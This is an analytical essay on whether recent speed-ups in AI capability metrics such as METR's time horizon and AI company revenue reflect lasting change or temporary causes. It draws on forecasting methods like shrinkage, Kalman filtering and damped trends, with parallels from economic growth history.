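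Developers can also raise scores by training on problems that resemble those in a benchmark. This doesn't change the measured growth rate if it inflates all scores by the same amount, but if companies do more of it each year, benchmark scores will rise faster than ability at other work. Kwa explains that METR has difficulty avoiding this because any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. To keep its scores from overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use in training.

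Agreement between benchmarks is only a partial defence against measurement error. Nathan Witkin, who wrote a critique of METR's graph, argued in a comment at Transformer that other benchmarks with similar trends share many of its faults. Many of their task lengths are guesses, and companies train heavily for all of them. Most models get similar results on METR's public and private tasks, which suggests that they have not simply memorised the public ones. But training on similar problems would improve results on both, so the comparison cannot show how much of the growth comes from such training.

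### Do capability scores have a unit?

Some critics reject using these scores to measure a growth rate because a gain from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not represent as much progress as a gain from 140 to 150. The spacing comes from the logistic function that Epoch AI uses to convert benchmark scores into capability scores. Another scale could rank the models in the same order but space them differently.

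If a model's score is C, its capability on another scale might be g(C), where g is any function that always increases. The rate of progress on that scale is

g′(C) × dC/dt.

Suppose that growth in the ECI doubles when the best models pass 140. On a scale where each point above 140 counts as half a point, the growth rate would not change. Whether progress has sped up therefore depends on the scale. Time horizons have a unit, human working time, but the same problem arises for anyone who treats each doubling as an equal step in ability.

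The objection is correct in general, but a change of scale explains a sudden change of pace less easily than a gradual one. A smooth change of scale turns a straight line into a gentle curve. To produce a sharp bend, the scale must change abruptly at the score the best models had reached when growth appeared to speed up.

Difficulty barely rises across METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. The best models crossed this flat stretch between late 2023 and early 2025, around the time of the apparent acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian provide evidence that it did not cause much of the bend in METR's chart. They estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After linear rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. They attribute this to METR's fitting method, which uses a model's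 results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in one range has little influence.

Both scales use the same test results and a logistic function, so they are not independent despite this match. If the logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of four doublings, an R² of 0.996 also still allows a typical gap of a quarter of a doubling between the scales, which could noticeably change a one-year slope.

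Many forecasts do not require each doubling of the metric to represent the same gain in ability. For example, a forecast of when a model will first pass half of a fixed set of eight-hour tasks relies on the trend in the metric continuing. Changing the scale would not affect whether that forecast is correct, as long as the models stayed in the same order.

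## How one-off gains and changing composition look like faster growth

Measurement error aside, a metric's growth in a given year, in doublings, is the underlying rate plus a departure for each cause of progress:

growth = g + x(training compute) + x(algorithms) + x(reinforcement learning) + x(inference) + x(data) + x(tools) + x(release timing)

The underlying rate g already includes what each cause contributes in an ordinary year. Each x is how far one cause's contribution was above or below that ordinary amount. Inference is the computation a model uses to answer a question after training, and tools are the software around the model.

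Release timing only moves growth from one year to another. Suppose a company launches a model in December, three months earlier than normal. With a doubling time of seven months, growth will be 2.14 doublings in the first year and 1.29 in the second, instead of 1.71 in each.

### When the causes average out

If the departures are independent, their variances add, so the typical departure of total growth is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₇². Independent departures partly cancel, since a good year for one cause is often a bad year for another. They cancel much less if one cause's departures are far larger than the rest, or if several causes tend to have good years together. In each row of this invented example, the seven typical departures add up to 0.84 doublings a year.

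| Seven causes | Typical departure of total growth |
|---|---|
| 0.12 each, independent | 0.32 |
| One of 0.60 and six of 0.04, independent | 0.61 |
| 0.12 each, with correlations of 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.12 each, always moving together | 0.84 |

By Greenblatt's figures, growth in 2025 was 0.96 doublings above the long-run rate. That is three times the typical departure in the first row, which would be remarkable, but only about one and a half times the typical departure in the second and third rows.

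Economists have the same problem in explaining why national output fluctuates. As Gabaix (2011) pointed out in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, a million equal firms whose output each varied by 12% a year would make the total vary by only 0.012%, far less than the 1% or so seen in practice. But real firms are very unequal. If firm i has a share sᵢ of output and all firms have the same volatility σ, the total has a volatility of

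σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + …).

For the United States in 2008, Gabaix put the square root at 5.3%, which gives 0.63%, about fifty times the figure for equal firms. Even a single company can noticeably affect national statistics. In December 2004, a one-time $24 billion Microsoft dividend raised growth in personal income from 0.6% to 3.7%.

AI progress also seems to depend on a few large causes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with different components to find which inventions had made training more efficient. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Most of the other changes they tested less than doubled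 efficiency. The 88% was extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so it is only a rough guide to the largest models.

More recently, reinforcement learning has been the main source of OpenAI's gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from later stages of training alone. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, Greenblatt thought o3 probably had a newer base model, but he still attributed most of its improvement over o1 to reinforcement learning.

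A single major invention can deliver gains for years. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, and they estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and several hundredfold at 2023 levels. The gains from such an invention will be steady if compute grows steadily. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, with only modest contributions from algorithms.

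If algorithms work better at larger scale, their contribution depends partly on compute. A company that expands its training runs unusually fast would then also get more out of its algorithms that year, and a chip shortage would slow both compute growth and algorithmic gains. Revenue links compute and data too, because a company with more revenue can buy more chips and more data at the same time.

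Other links between causes make the trend steadier. In another post for Redwood Research, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argues that companies constantly shift effort to whichever approach looks most promising. When one approach stalls, another gets more staff and computing power, so one tends to improve faster in years when the other slows. He thinks most advances that feel like breakthroughs inside a company merely keep the trend going. He counts perhaps two in the last 20 years or so that broke the trend: deep learning at large scale, and possibly the scaling up of generative pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. METR's time horizon fits this view, as it rose surprisingly smoothly while the main source of gains shifted from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

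### The effect of one jump on the slope

A straight line fitted across a level shift, or one-time jump, of J doublings will be too steep. If scores are spread evenly over a window of length T, and the jump comes a fraction p of the way through, the least-squares formula gives an extra slope of

J × ∫(t − T/2)dt / ∫(t − T/2)²dt,

where the upper integral runs from pT to T and the lower one from 0 to T. The upper integral is p(1 − p)T²/2 and the lower one is T³/12, so

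extra slope = 6p(1 − p) × J/T.

A jump in the middle of the window (p = 1/2) adds 1.5J/T to the fitted slope. This is more than J/T, the error from comparing only the first and last scores, because the line is fitted to all the scores, which are low throughout the first half and high throughout the second. A jump near either end has less effect.

The table shows what a jump of one doubling does to a true doubling time of seven months.

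| Position of the jump | Extra slope | Apparent doubling time, one-year window | Apparent doubling time, six-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way from either end | 0.54J/T | 5.3 months | 6.7 months |
| One quarter of the way from either end | 1.13J/T | 4.2 months | 6.3 months |
| In the middle | 1.5J/T | 3.7 months | 6.1 months |

With only six releases in the year, as in the earlier worked example, a jump in the middle adds 1.29J/T instead of 1.5J/T.

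A jump of nearly this size is plausible. Greenblatt estimates that a one-off fourfold gain in training efficiency would be worth around half a year of progress, or 0.86 doublings at the long-run pace. A jump like that in the middle of a one-year window would make the doubling time look like four months.

The arrival of reasoning models may have been a one-off jump, because companies can switch to them only once, though they can keep improving them afterward. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to a major algorithmic innovation rather than a large increase in training compute.

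A forecaster who extended the 3.7-month doubling time for two years from the newest score would end up three doublings too high, a factor of eight. One-year slopes remain too steep as long as the window includes the jump. When the jump drops out of the window, the slope falls back to 1.71 doublings a year, and growth appears to slow although the underlying rate has not changed.

### Reinforcement learning from a low base

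A transient factor has a similar effect, spread over a longer period. Reinforcement learning may be one, because companies used little computing power for it at first and could scale it up quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1 and released it four months later. That pace is equivalent to a thousandfold increase a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

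At those rates, reinforcement learning's share of the total would grow 250-fold a year. If it began at 1%, it would take up the entire training budget within ten months. If it began at 0.1%, that would take only five months longer. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow no faster than the budget, which grows about fourfold a year.

How much this slows progress depends on the returns to compute. OpenAI's published curves suggest that each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises scores by a roughly constant amount. Thousandfold growth in a year equals three tenfold increases, while fourfold growth equals only about 0.6 of one, so the yearly gain from extra reinforcement-learning compute would fall by about four fifths.

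The first increases in reinforcement learning also add little to the total cost of training. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the industry was at a "crossover point", where the new method was still cheap enough to scale very quickly.

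Outsiders did not know how little compute reinforcement learning had started from. Epoch AI thought that o1, and most likely o3, had used less compute for reinforcement learning than the largest training runs used in total. If the gap was less than a thousandfold, scaling could slow within about a year. In May 2025, Greenblatt guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training. He thought there was room for around 30 times more, which would have lasted about six months at the pace of growth from o1 to o3.

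The argument's main weakness is that it covers only compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, and these could keep improving after compute growth slows. On both estimates, the slowdown in scaling should have begun by about mid-2026, but the ECI was still growing at its faster pace that June. Either companies had more room to scale than outsiders thought, or other improvements took over, as Greenblatt's point about shifting effort would suggest. In a single-company version of the argument, Anthropic's recent speed-up is the result of reinforcement learning arriving late there.

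### More computation for each answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, makes a related argument about inference. Reinforcement learning teaches models to make good use of long chains of reasoning, but somebody has to pay for the extra reasoning every time a model is used, whereas training costs can be spread over all the users.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the gains a reasoning model makes with the same amount of output from those it makes by reasoning for longer. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. On difficult competition mathematics, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher with the same amount of output. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. The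 share from longer reasoning was 63% on a set of advanced science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Ord could not test whether later generations of reasoning models show the same pattern.

Gains of this kind run out when the model becomes too expensive to be worth using. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work they replace. METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that an unsustainable rise in inference spending caused part of METR's trend. He called the evidence moderate and warned that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that might be several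 times too high.

Greenblatt replied in a Redwood Research post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A longer task takes a model more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. The important trend is in the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost.

Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $1, when an engineer would charge $120. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $8, it still costs less than 1% of what the engineer would charge, and the next model can repeat the gain. If the successor needs $80 instead, its cost as a share of the engineer's price has risen tenfold to about 8%, and another tenfold rise would bring it close to the full price. Only in this second case does part of the longer horizon come from spending a larger share of the engineer's price, a source of growth that will soon run out.

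Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, but he illustrated his argument with invented data. METR's records of token use (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write) support his view. When recent frontier models succeed at tasks near their 50% horizon, they cost about 3% as much as a human, and this fraction has not risen from one model to the next. The true fraction could be higher, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, but this would not obviously hide an upward trend.

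Falling prices also make inference gains less temporary, because companies can use more computation for each answer without spending more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in cost, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

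### What a temporary speed-up leaves behind

Even a temporary speed-up leaves capabilities higher than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years, then goes back to doubling every seven months. Over those two years, a one-hour horizon grows to 116 hours, instead of 11 hours at the slower pace. From then on, horizons are about ten times longer than they would have been, and models reach each milestone two years earlier.

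A forecaster who correctly expects a speed-up to end should start the new forecast from the latest level and use the old growth rate. Returning to the old trend line would make the forecast ten times too low. The old line would be the better guide only if the apparent speed-up had been measurement error.

### Growth from a changing mix

The growth rate of a total can rise even if none of its parts grows any faster. Benjamin Todd discusses an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he uses revenue to measure AI progress because it is hard to game. The combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

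OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of the total increased. This shift looks like a steady acceleration. Two imaginary firms with constant growth rates illustrate the effect. One starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold.

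| | Slower firm | Faster firm | Total | Growth of total | Faster firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 | | 10% |
| After 1 year | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold | 24% |
| After 2 years | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold | 48% |
| After 3 years | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold | 72% |

Neither firm's growth has sped up. The total's growth is the average of the two firms' growth, weighted by each firm's share at the start of the year. In the first year that is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.15.

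The same thing happens with any number of firms. Let gᵢ be the continuous growth rate of firm i, sᵢ its share of the total, and ḡ the growth rate of the total, which is the sum of sᵢgᵢ. If every gᵢ is constant, then

dḡ/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)².

The right-hand side is the variance of the firms' growth rates, weighted by share, and it can't be negative. So if each part of a total grows at a constant rate, and those rates differ, the total's growth rate keeps rising toward that of the fastest part but never exceeds it.

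Changing composition explains only part of the faster revenue growth in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026, including $9 billion for Anthropic. These figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. If OpenAI had kept growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue would have grown about 5.5-fold in 2026, well below the eightfold rate Todd reported early in the year.

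The difference came from Anthropic, which more than tripled its revenue in the first quarter. Todd gives this as an annual rate of 81-fold. Annualising a quarter's growth means raising it to the fourth power, so even a one-time tripling looks like 81-fold growth a year.

That pace did not last. Anthropic's run rate reportedly rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $81 billion at the end of October, equivalent to growth of about 2.4-fold a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's run rate was flat at $50 billion at the end of November, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (2026).

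Together the two companies had reached about $131 billion, which implies growth at a rate of five- to sixfold a year since January. This is close to the 5.5-fold expected from composition alone. The match is partly a coincidence, because over the year Anthropic grew faster than tenfold and OpenAI slower than 3.5-fold. The total is also rough, because the two companies' figures are a month apart and they count revenue differently.

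An acceleration caused by composition is real, and it can continue as long as the faster-growing part keeps its pace. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep its pace, because some of its growth came from taking market share from OpenAI, and a company that already has most of the market can't gain much more share. The two imaginary firms don't face this limit because their growth rates don't depend on each other.

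Capability metrics that follow the frontier can change pace even more abruptly, because they track only the best model instead of adding all the models together. Suppose the leading company's models improve by two doublings a year, while a rival starts two doublings behind and improves by three. For two years, the rival's faster progress has no effect on the frontier. Then the rival takes the lead, and the frontier's growth rate rises from two doublings a year to three. On a log-scale chart, the frontier would bend sharply at that point, even though each company's own line would be straight.

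## Why forecasters expect an unexplained deviation to fade

When a metric speeds up, outsiders can rarely tell which of these causes is responsible. They did not know, for instance, how much computing power OpenAI had used on reinforcement learning for o3. Many forecasters therefore start by assuming that an unusual growth rate will mostly fade, even if they cannot explain it. They do not assume that the ability already gained will be lost.

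### Causes that nobody has named

Temporary causes affect a metric every year, and most of them leave no public trace. Lasting changes in the underlying growth rate seem to be rarer. Greenblatt counts perhaps two in AI over about 20 years. If that is right, a moderately fast year is more likely to come from temporary causes than from a lasting change.

When observers miss most temporary causes, failing to find one is only weak evidence that a deviation will last. Suppose they identify a temporary cause in three out of ten cases where one exists. Their search then fails 70% of the time when there is a temporary cause and every time when there isn't, so a failed search multiplies the odds of a lasting change by only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If they could identify nine in ten, a failed search would multiply the odds by ten. Several small causes may also have coincided, leaving no single cause to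 find.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, applied this argument to forecasts that China and India would keep growing at their recent pace. They expected both countries to slow down, mainly because "that is what rapid growth does", but were much less sure why, how or when. They compared the countries to a baseball player on a hot streak, whose batting average will probably fall whether or not anyone can explain the streak. In their view, forecasters should have to give a reason for expecting unusual growth to continue, but not for expecting it to fade.

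The argument depends on how common lasting changes are compared with temporary deviations of the same size. If the two are equally common, an unexplained fast year is as likely to be the start of a new growth rate as to be temporary. Temporary causes that usually shift growth by 0.3 doublings a year will hardly ever shift it by 1.3, so a very large deviation can be evidence of a lasting change even if such changes are rare.

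### How far to move the estimate

A forecaster does not have to choose between the old rate and the new one. Shrinkage moves the noisy recent estimate part of the way back towards the long-run rate:

estimate = long-run rate + w × (recent rate − long-run rate), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the underlying growth rate from one period to another, and s is the standard error of the recent estimate. The formula averages two guesses about the current rate. The long-run rate is typically wrong by τ, because the underlying rate may have moved, and the recent rate by s. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each guess by one over the square of its typical error. The recent rate's share of the weight is then (1/s²)/(1/s² + 1/τ²), which simplifies to w.

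Suppose the long-run rate is 1.71 doublings a year, the recent rate is 3.0 and τ is 0.4. With one year of data, s is 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, so

w = 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31

estimate = 1.71 + 0.31 × 1.29 = 2.11 doublings a year.

That is a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with 7 months at the long-run rate and 4 months at the recent one. If the fast pace continues for a second year, s falls to 0.23 and w rises to 0.75. The estimate becomes 2.68 doublings a year, or one every 4.5 months.

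These inputs are illustrative, and τ is the most uncertain. A value of 0.4 means the underlying doubling time is between 5.7 and 9.2 months about two thirds of the time. The table shows the estimated doubling time for other values of τ.

| Length of the fast period | s | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60 | 6.5 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 2 years | 0.23 | 5.3 months | 4.5 months | 4.1 months |
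| 3 years | 0.13 | 4.6 months | 4.2 months | 4.0 months |

The choice of τ matters a lot after one year but makes little difference after three. Greenblatt's figures were 1.74 doublings a year in the long run and 2.70 in 2025, and he forecast about 2.15. That implies a w of about 0.4, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.5 if s is 0.6.

These values of s include only the scatter of individual scores, but temporary causes that affect a whole year's models also increase s. If such causes typically shift a year's growth by 0.5 doublings, s for one year rises to √(0.36 + 0.25), or 0.78, and the estimated doubling time becomes 6.1 months. After two fast years with unrelated temporary causes, the estimate would be about 5.2 months. If a single temporary cause lasted through both years, averaging them would not reduce its effect, so the second year would add little information and the estimate would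 be 5.6 months.

The formula also assumes that underlying rates follow a bell curve, on which a rate as high as 3.0 would occur about once in 1,600 periods. If growth rates instead stay constant for years and then jump, the true rate may be either about 1.7 or about 3.0. An estimate of 2.11 would then be an average of the two and close to neither. It could still be the best single number for predicting next year's growth, but a forecaster should describe both possibilities.

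### Updating the estimate each year

In 1956, Milton Friedman proposed that people predict their future income from a weighted average of past incomes, in which each year counts for a fixed percentage less than the year after it. He had no formal derivation for this rule. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, the economist John Muth worked backwards from the rule in 1960 to find the kind of series for which it would give the best forecasts. Such a series has two kinds of random change, one that lasts for a single period and one that persists through all later periods.

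Applied to growth rates, Friedman's rule is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest rate − old estimate).

The gain, K, is the fraction of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. The economist Phillip Cagan, who used the same rule for inflation, considered the gain a matter of psychology. McCulloch (2005), in *The Kalman Foundations of Adaptive Least Squares, With Application to U.S. Inflation*, points out that the right value depends on the series itself.

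Rudolf Kalman independently reached the same result in 1960, and his method, the Kalman filter, also gives the best gain for each year. It repeats the shrinkage calculation annually, with the previous estimate in place of the long-run rate. Let P be the squared uncertainty in that estimate, including an allowance for any lasting change since it was made. Then

K = P/(P + s²).

After the update, the squared uncertainty falls to (1 − K)P. Before the next update, the forecaster adds q², where q is the typical size of a year's lasting change. The gain starts high, because the first few observations are all the forecaster has. It then falls towards a limit, which McCulloch writes as 1/T, with

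T = ½ + √(¼ + s²/q²).

T is the effective number of observations behind the estimate. If the underlying rate never changes, q is zero and T grows without limit, so the filter averages all the data. In QuantEcon's example, the temporary variation is five times as large as the typical lasting change, so T is 5.5 and K is 0.18. The latest observation gets 18% of the weight, the one before it 15%, and all those more than ten periods old 14% combined.

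Muth also showed that for such a series the best forecast for the next period is also the best forecast for every later period. The forecaster discounts the surprise immediately and projects a constant pace, without expecting a gradual return to a fixed average. If fast growth continues, the estimate keeps rising and the old average gradually loses its influence.

Suppose that, for an AI metric, s is 0.6 and q is 0.2, which makes K 0.28. Measured growth has been steady at 1.71 doublings a year and then jumps to 3.0. The table shows how the estimated doubling time changes if the jump is permanent and if growth returns to 1.71 after a year, assuming no further noise.

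| Years since the jump began | Jump is permanent | Jump lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 5.1 months | 6.1 months |
| 3 | 4.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 5 | 4.4 months | 6.6 months |

With a higher gain, the estimate would adjust to the permanent jump sooner but would also move too far after the temporary one. No fixed gain avoids both errors. This simple filter is slower than necessary because it treats each year's growth as a separate measurement. A single line fitted across two years also uses the difference in level between them, which is why two fast years counted for more in the shrinkage example. A fuller Kalman filter would track the level and the growth rate together.

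### How long fast growth lasts in national economies

AI metrics cover too few years to show how often fast growth fades, but national economies provide a much larger sample. *Good Policy or Good Luck* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared countries' growth in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between decades. Leaving out Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan halved the correlation between growth in 1960–73 and growth in 1974–88.

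Most of the country characteristics that economists had often used to explain growth, such as education levels and political stability, were too stable to account for growth rates that changed so much. Their correlations from one decade to the next were 0.6 to 0.9. Temporary shocks explained part of the variation in growth. In the 1980s, an improvement in export prices relative to import prices worth 1% of GDP a year was associated with about 0.85 percentage points of extra annual growth.

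Measurement error could also have made growth look less persistent than it was. If the estimate of GDP in 1970 was too high, growth would look too fast in the 1960s and too slow in the 1970s. To check this, Easterly and colleagues left a gap of one or more years between the periods, so they no longer shared an endpoint. If this kind of error had been important, the gap should have raised the correlation, but the correlation stayed the same or fell.

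Two decades later, Pritchett and Summers repeated the comparison with newer data for up to 142 countries.

| Decades compared | Correlation | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The regression coefficient plays the same role as w. A country whose growth was 4 percentage points above average in one decade was, on average, only 0.8 to 1.5 points above average in the next. China's income per person had been growing by 9.7% a year, but a version of the regression that also allowed for poorer countries catching up predicted growth of 5.0% a year for 2013–2023 and 3.3% a year for the following decade.

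Professional forecasters expected deviations in growth to fade less than they had in the past. In the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–18, the coefficient on past growth was 0.48, while the actual coefficient over a comparable earlier period had been 0.26.

East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014) objected that rapid growth in China and India had been unusually consistent for 30 years. A steady record makes the recent rate more precise, which is a reason to use a higher w for those countries. Pritchett and Summers agreed that China was exceptional. Its growth had exceeded 6% a year since 1977, longer than any other country's in their data. They also found that fast growth persisted more than slow growth. For 1980–2011, the average coefficient was 0.44 for countries growing faster than the mean and 0.07 for those growing more slowly.

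The evidence that deviations fade is weaker for forecasts of a year or two. Pritchett and Summers listed 28 episodes in which a country grew by more than 6% a year. The median length was nine years, and median growth in the following episode was 2.1%, close to the world average. Anyone who predicted during such an episode that growth was about to slow would usually have been wrong. Their method ignored episodes shorter than eight years, so we can't tell from the list how many booms ended after one or two years.

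Lasting changes were not especially rare either. Growth in developing countries often shifted abruptly from one pace to another, and these shifts accounted for much of the variation in growth rates. A change that lasts nine years is temporary compared with a century of economic history, but it would be a new trend for someone forecasting AI two years ahead. The country data therefore support the expectation that exceptional growth will eventually end, even when nobody can say why. They can't be used to set w for AI, because they come from comparing many countries with each other over whole decades, while an AI forecaster compares one metric with its own past.

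### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions provide evidence over shorter periods. The organisers give competitors thousands of real series, hold back the latest values, and score each method on how well it predicts them. One method that has done well is the damped trend. It estimates a series' current level ℓ and its recent growth per period b, and then assumes that growth shrinks by a constant factor φ each period:

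forecast h periods ahead = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b.

If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is 0.8, growth is 80% of its current pace in the next period and 64% in the one after. Total future growth then never exceeds four periods' growth at the current pace.

Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, call the damped trend method a benchmark that has been difficult to beat. They fitted it to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition and estimated φ from the data. The best fit included damping in 84% of the series with one way of setting the starting values and in 70% with another. They interpret φ as a measure of how persistent a trend is. In the statistical model they use to justify the method, the current trend continues into the next period with probability φ and otherwise ends suddenly.

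M4, the competition after M3, had 100,000 time series. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists five principles drawn from the competitions and the researchers' own work, with damping first. The Theta method, which won M3, in effect projects only half of a series' estimated trend. Castle and colleagues designed a simpler version that also halves the trend, although they call the choice of one half arbitrary.

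These methods forecast that growth will shrink towards zero, which would be strange for a metric that has grown exponentially for years. For AI, it makes more sense to damp only the difference between recent growth and the long-run rate. Suppose a forecaster estimates that growth is now 0.4 doublings a year above the long-run rate, and expects this excess to halve every year. The excess will add 0.2 doublings next year, 0.1 the year after, and never more than 0.4 in total. Without damping, it would add 2 doublings in five years, making the forecast about three times as high as the damped one.

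Damping improves forecasts across the many competition series, which cover subjects such as finance, industry and demography, but a particular series can still keep its new pace. Castle and colleagues also recommend updating estimates as data arrive, especially after a forecast has failed.

### The productivity revival of the 1990s

Forecasters in the 1990s discounted a lasting change in American productivity growth for too long. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5% in the 1970s, and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. Economists now date the revival to the mid-1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of long-run growth that forecasters published at the time.

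| Early in | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

In 1997, when the revival was already under way, all three estimates were at or below their 1995 level. That year the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, which matched the average of the previous 23 years. The large increases came only in 2000.

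Forecasters had been just as slow to recognize the slowdown of the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of long-run growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to recognize the full size of the slowdown.

A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.115 a year closely reproduced the forecasters' estimates in both decades, including the small dips in 1997 and 2002. This gain is appropriate if temporary variation is about eight times as large as a typical year's lasting change. At this gain, a forecaster's estimate reflects less than half of a lasting change after five years and about 70% after ten.

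The early data were wrong, so excessive caution was only part of the problem. The official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 rose from 0.7% in January 1997 to 1.3% a year later, 2.5% in 1999 and 2.7% in 2000, partly because statisticians changed how they measured output. Until 1998, the available figures showed no sign of a revival. A forecaster using nearly double the gain, 0.219, would have estimated long-run growth at 0.8% in 1997, even further from the truth. In 1999, both gains would have produced an estimate of 1.4%.

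Accurate data would not have solved the problem either. When Edge and colleagues applied the lower gain to the revised figures available in 2004, the estimate rose by only 0.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2000, and the total rise did not reach 0.9 points until 2004. The higher gain would have produced a rise of 0.5 points by 2000, well short of the full change.

Forecasters could not reliably know in advance which gain to use. Edge and colleagues note that published estimates of the gain have very wide confidence intervals, and that one interval includes zero. A gain of zero would mean never updating.

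More data from the same period can help where changing the gain cannot. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella report in *Following the Trend* that a model combining many economic series can detect changes in long-run growth quickly and reliably from the data available at the time. They also find that long-run US growth fell again, probably before the 2007–09 recession, and that productivity was the main reason. Forecasters who took until the early 2000s to accept the revival therefore had correct new estimates for only a few years.

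AI forecasters face a similar problem when METR changes its task suite and revises its estimates. If forecasters leave out the risk of such revisions when they measure s, they will trust the latest figures too much, whether or not those figures suggest faster growth.

### When the old data describe a different regime

The main objection to shrinkage is that the long-run rate may describe a process that no longer exists. METR's trend starts in 2019, years before companies trained reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. If progress now depends on different methods, its speed under the old ones may be a poor guide to its future speed. In the formula, the long-run rate would then be the wrong starting point, or τ would be too small.

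The objection is strongest when someone can identify a lasting change in how AI progress happens and explain why it should raise the growth rate. A new method alone is weaker evidence because the long-run trend already includes at least one change of method, the shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

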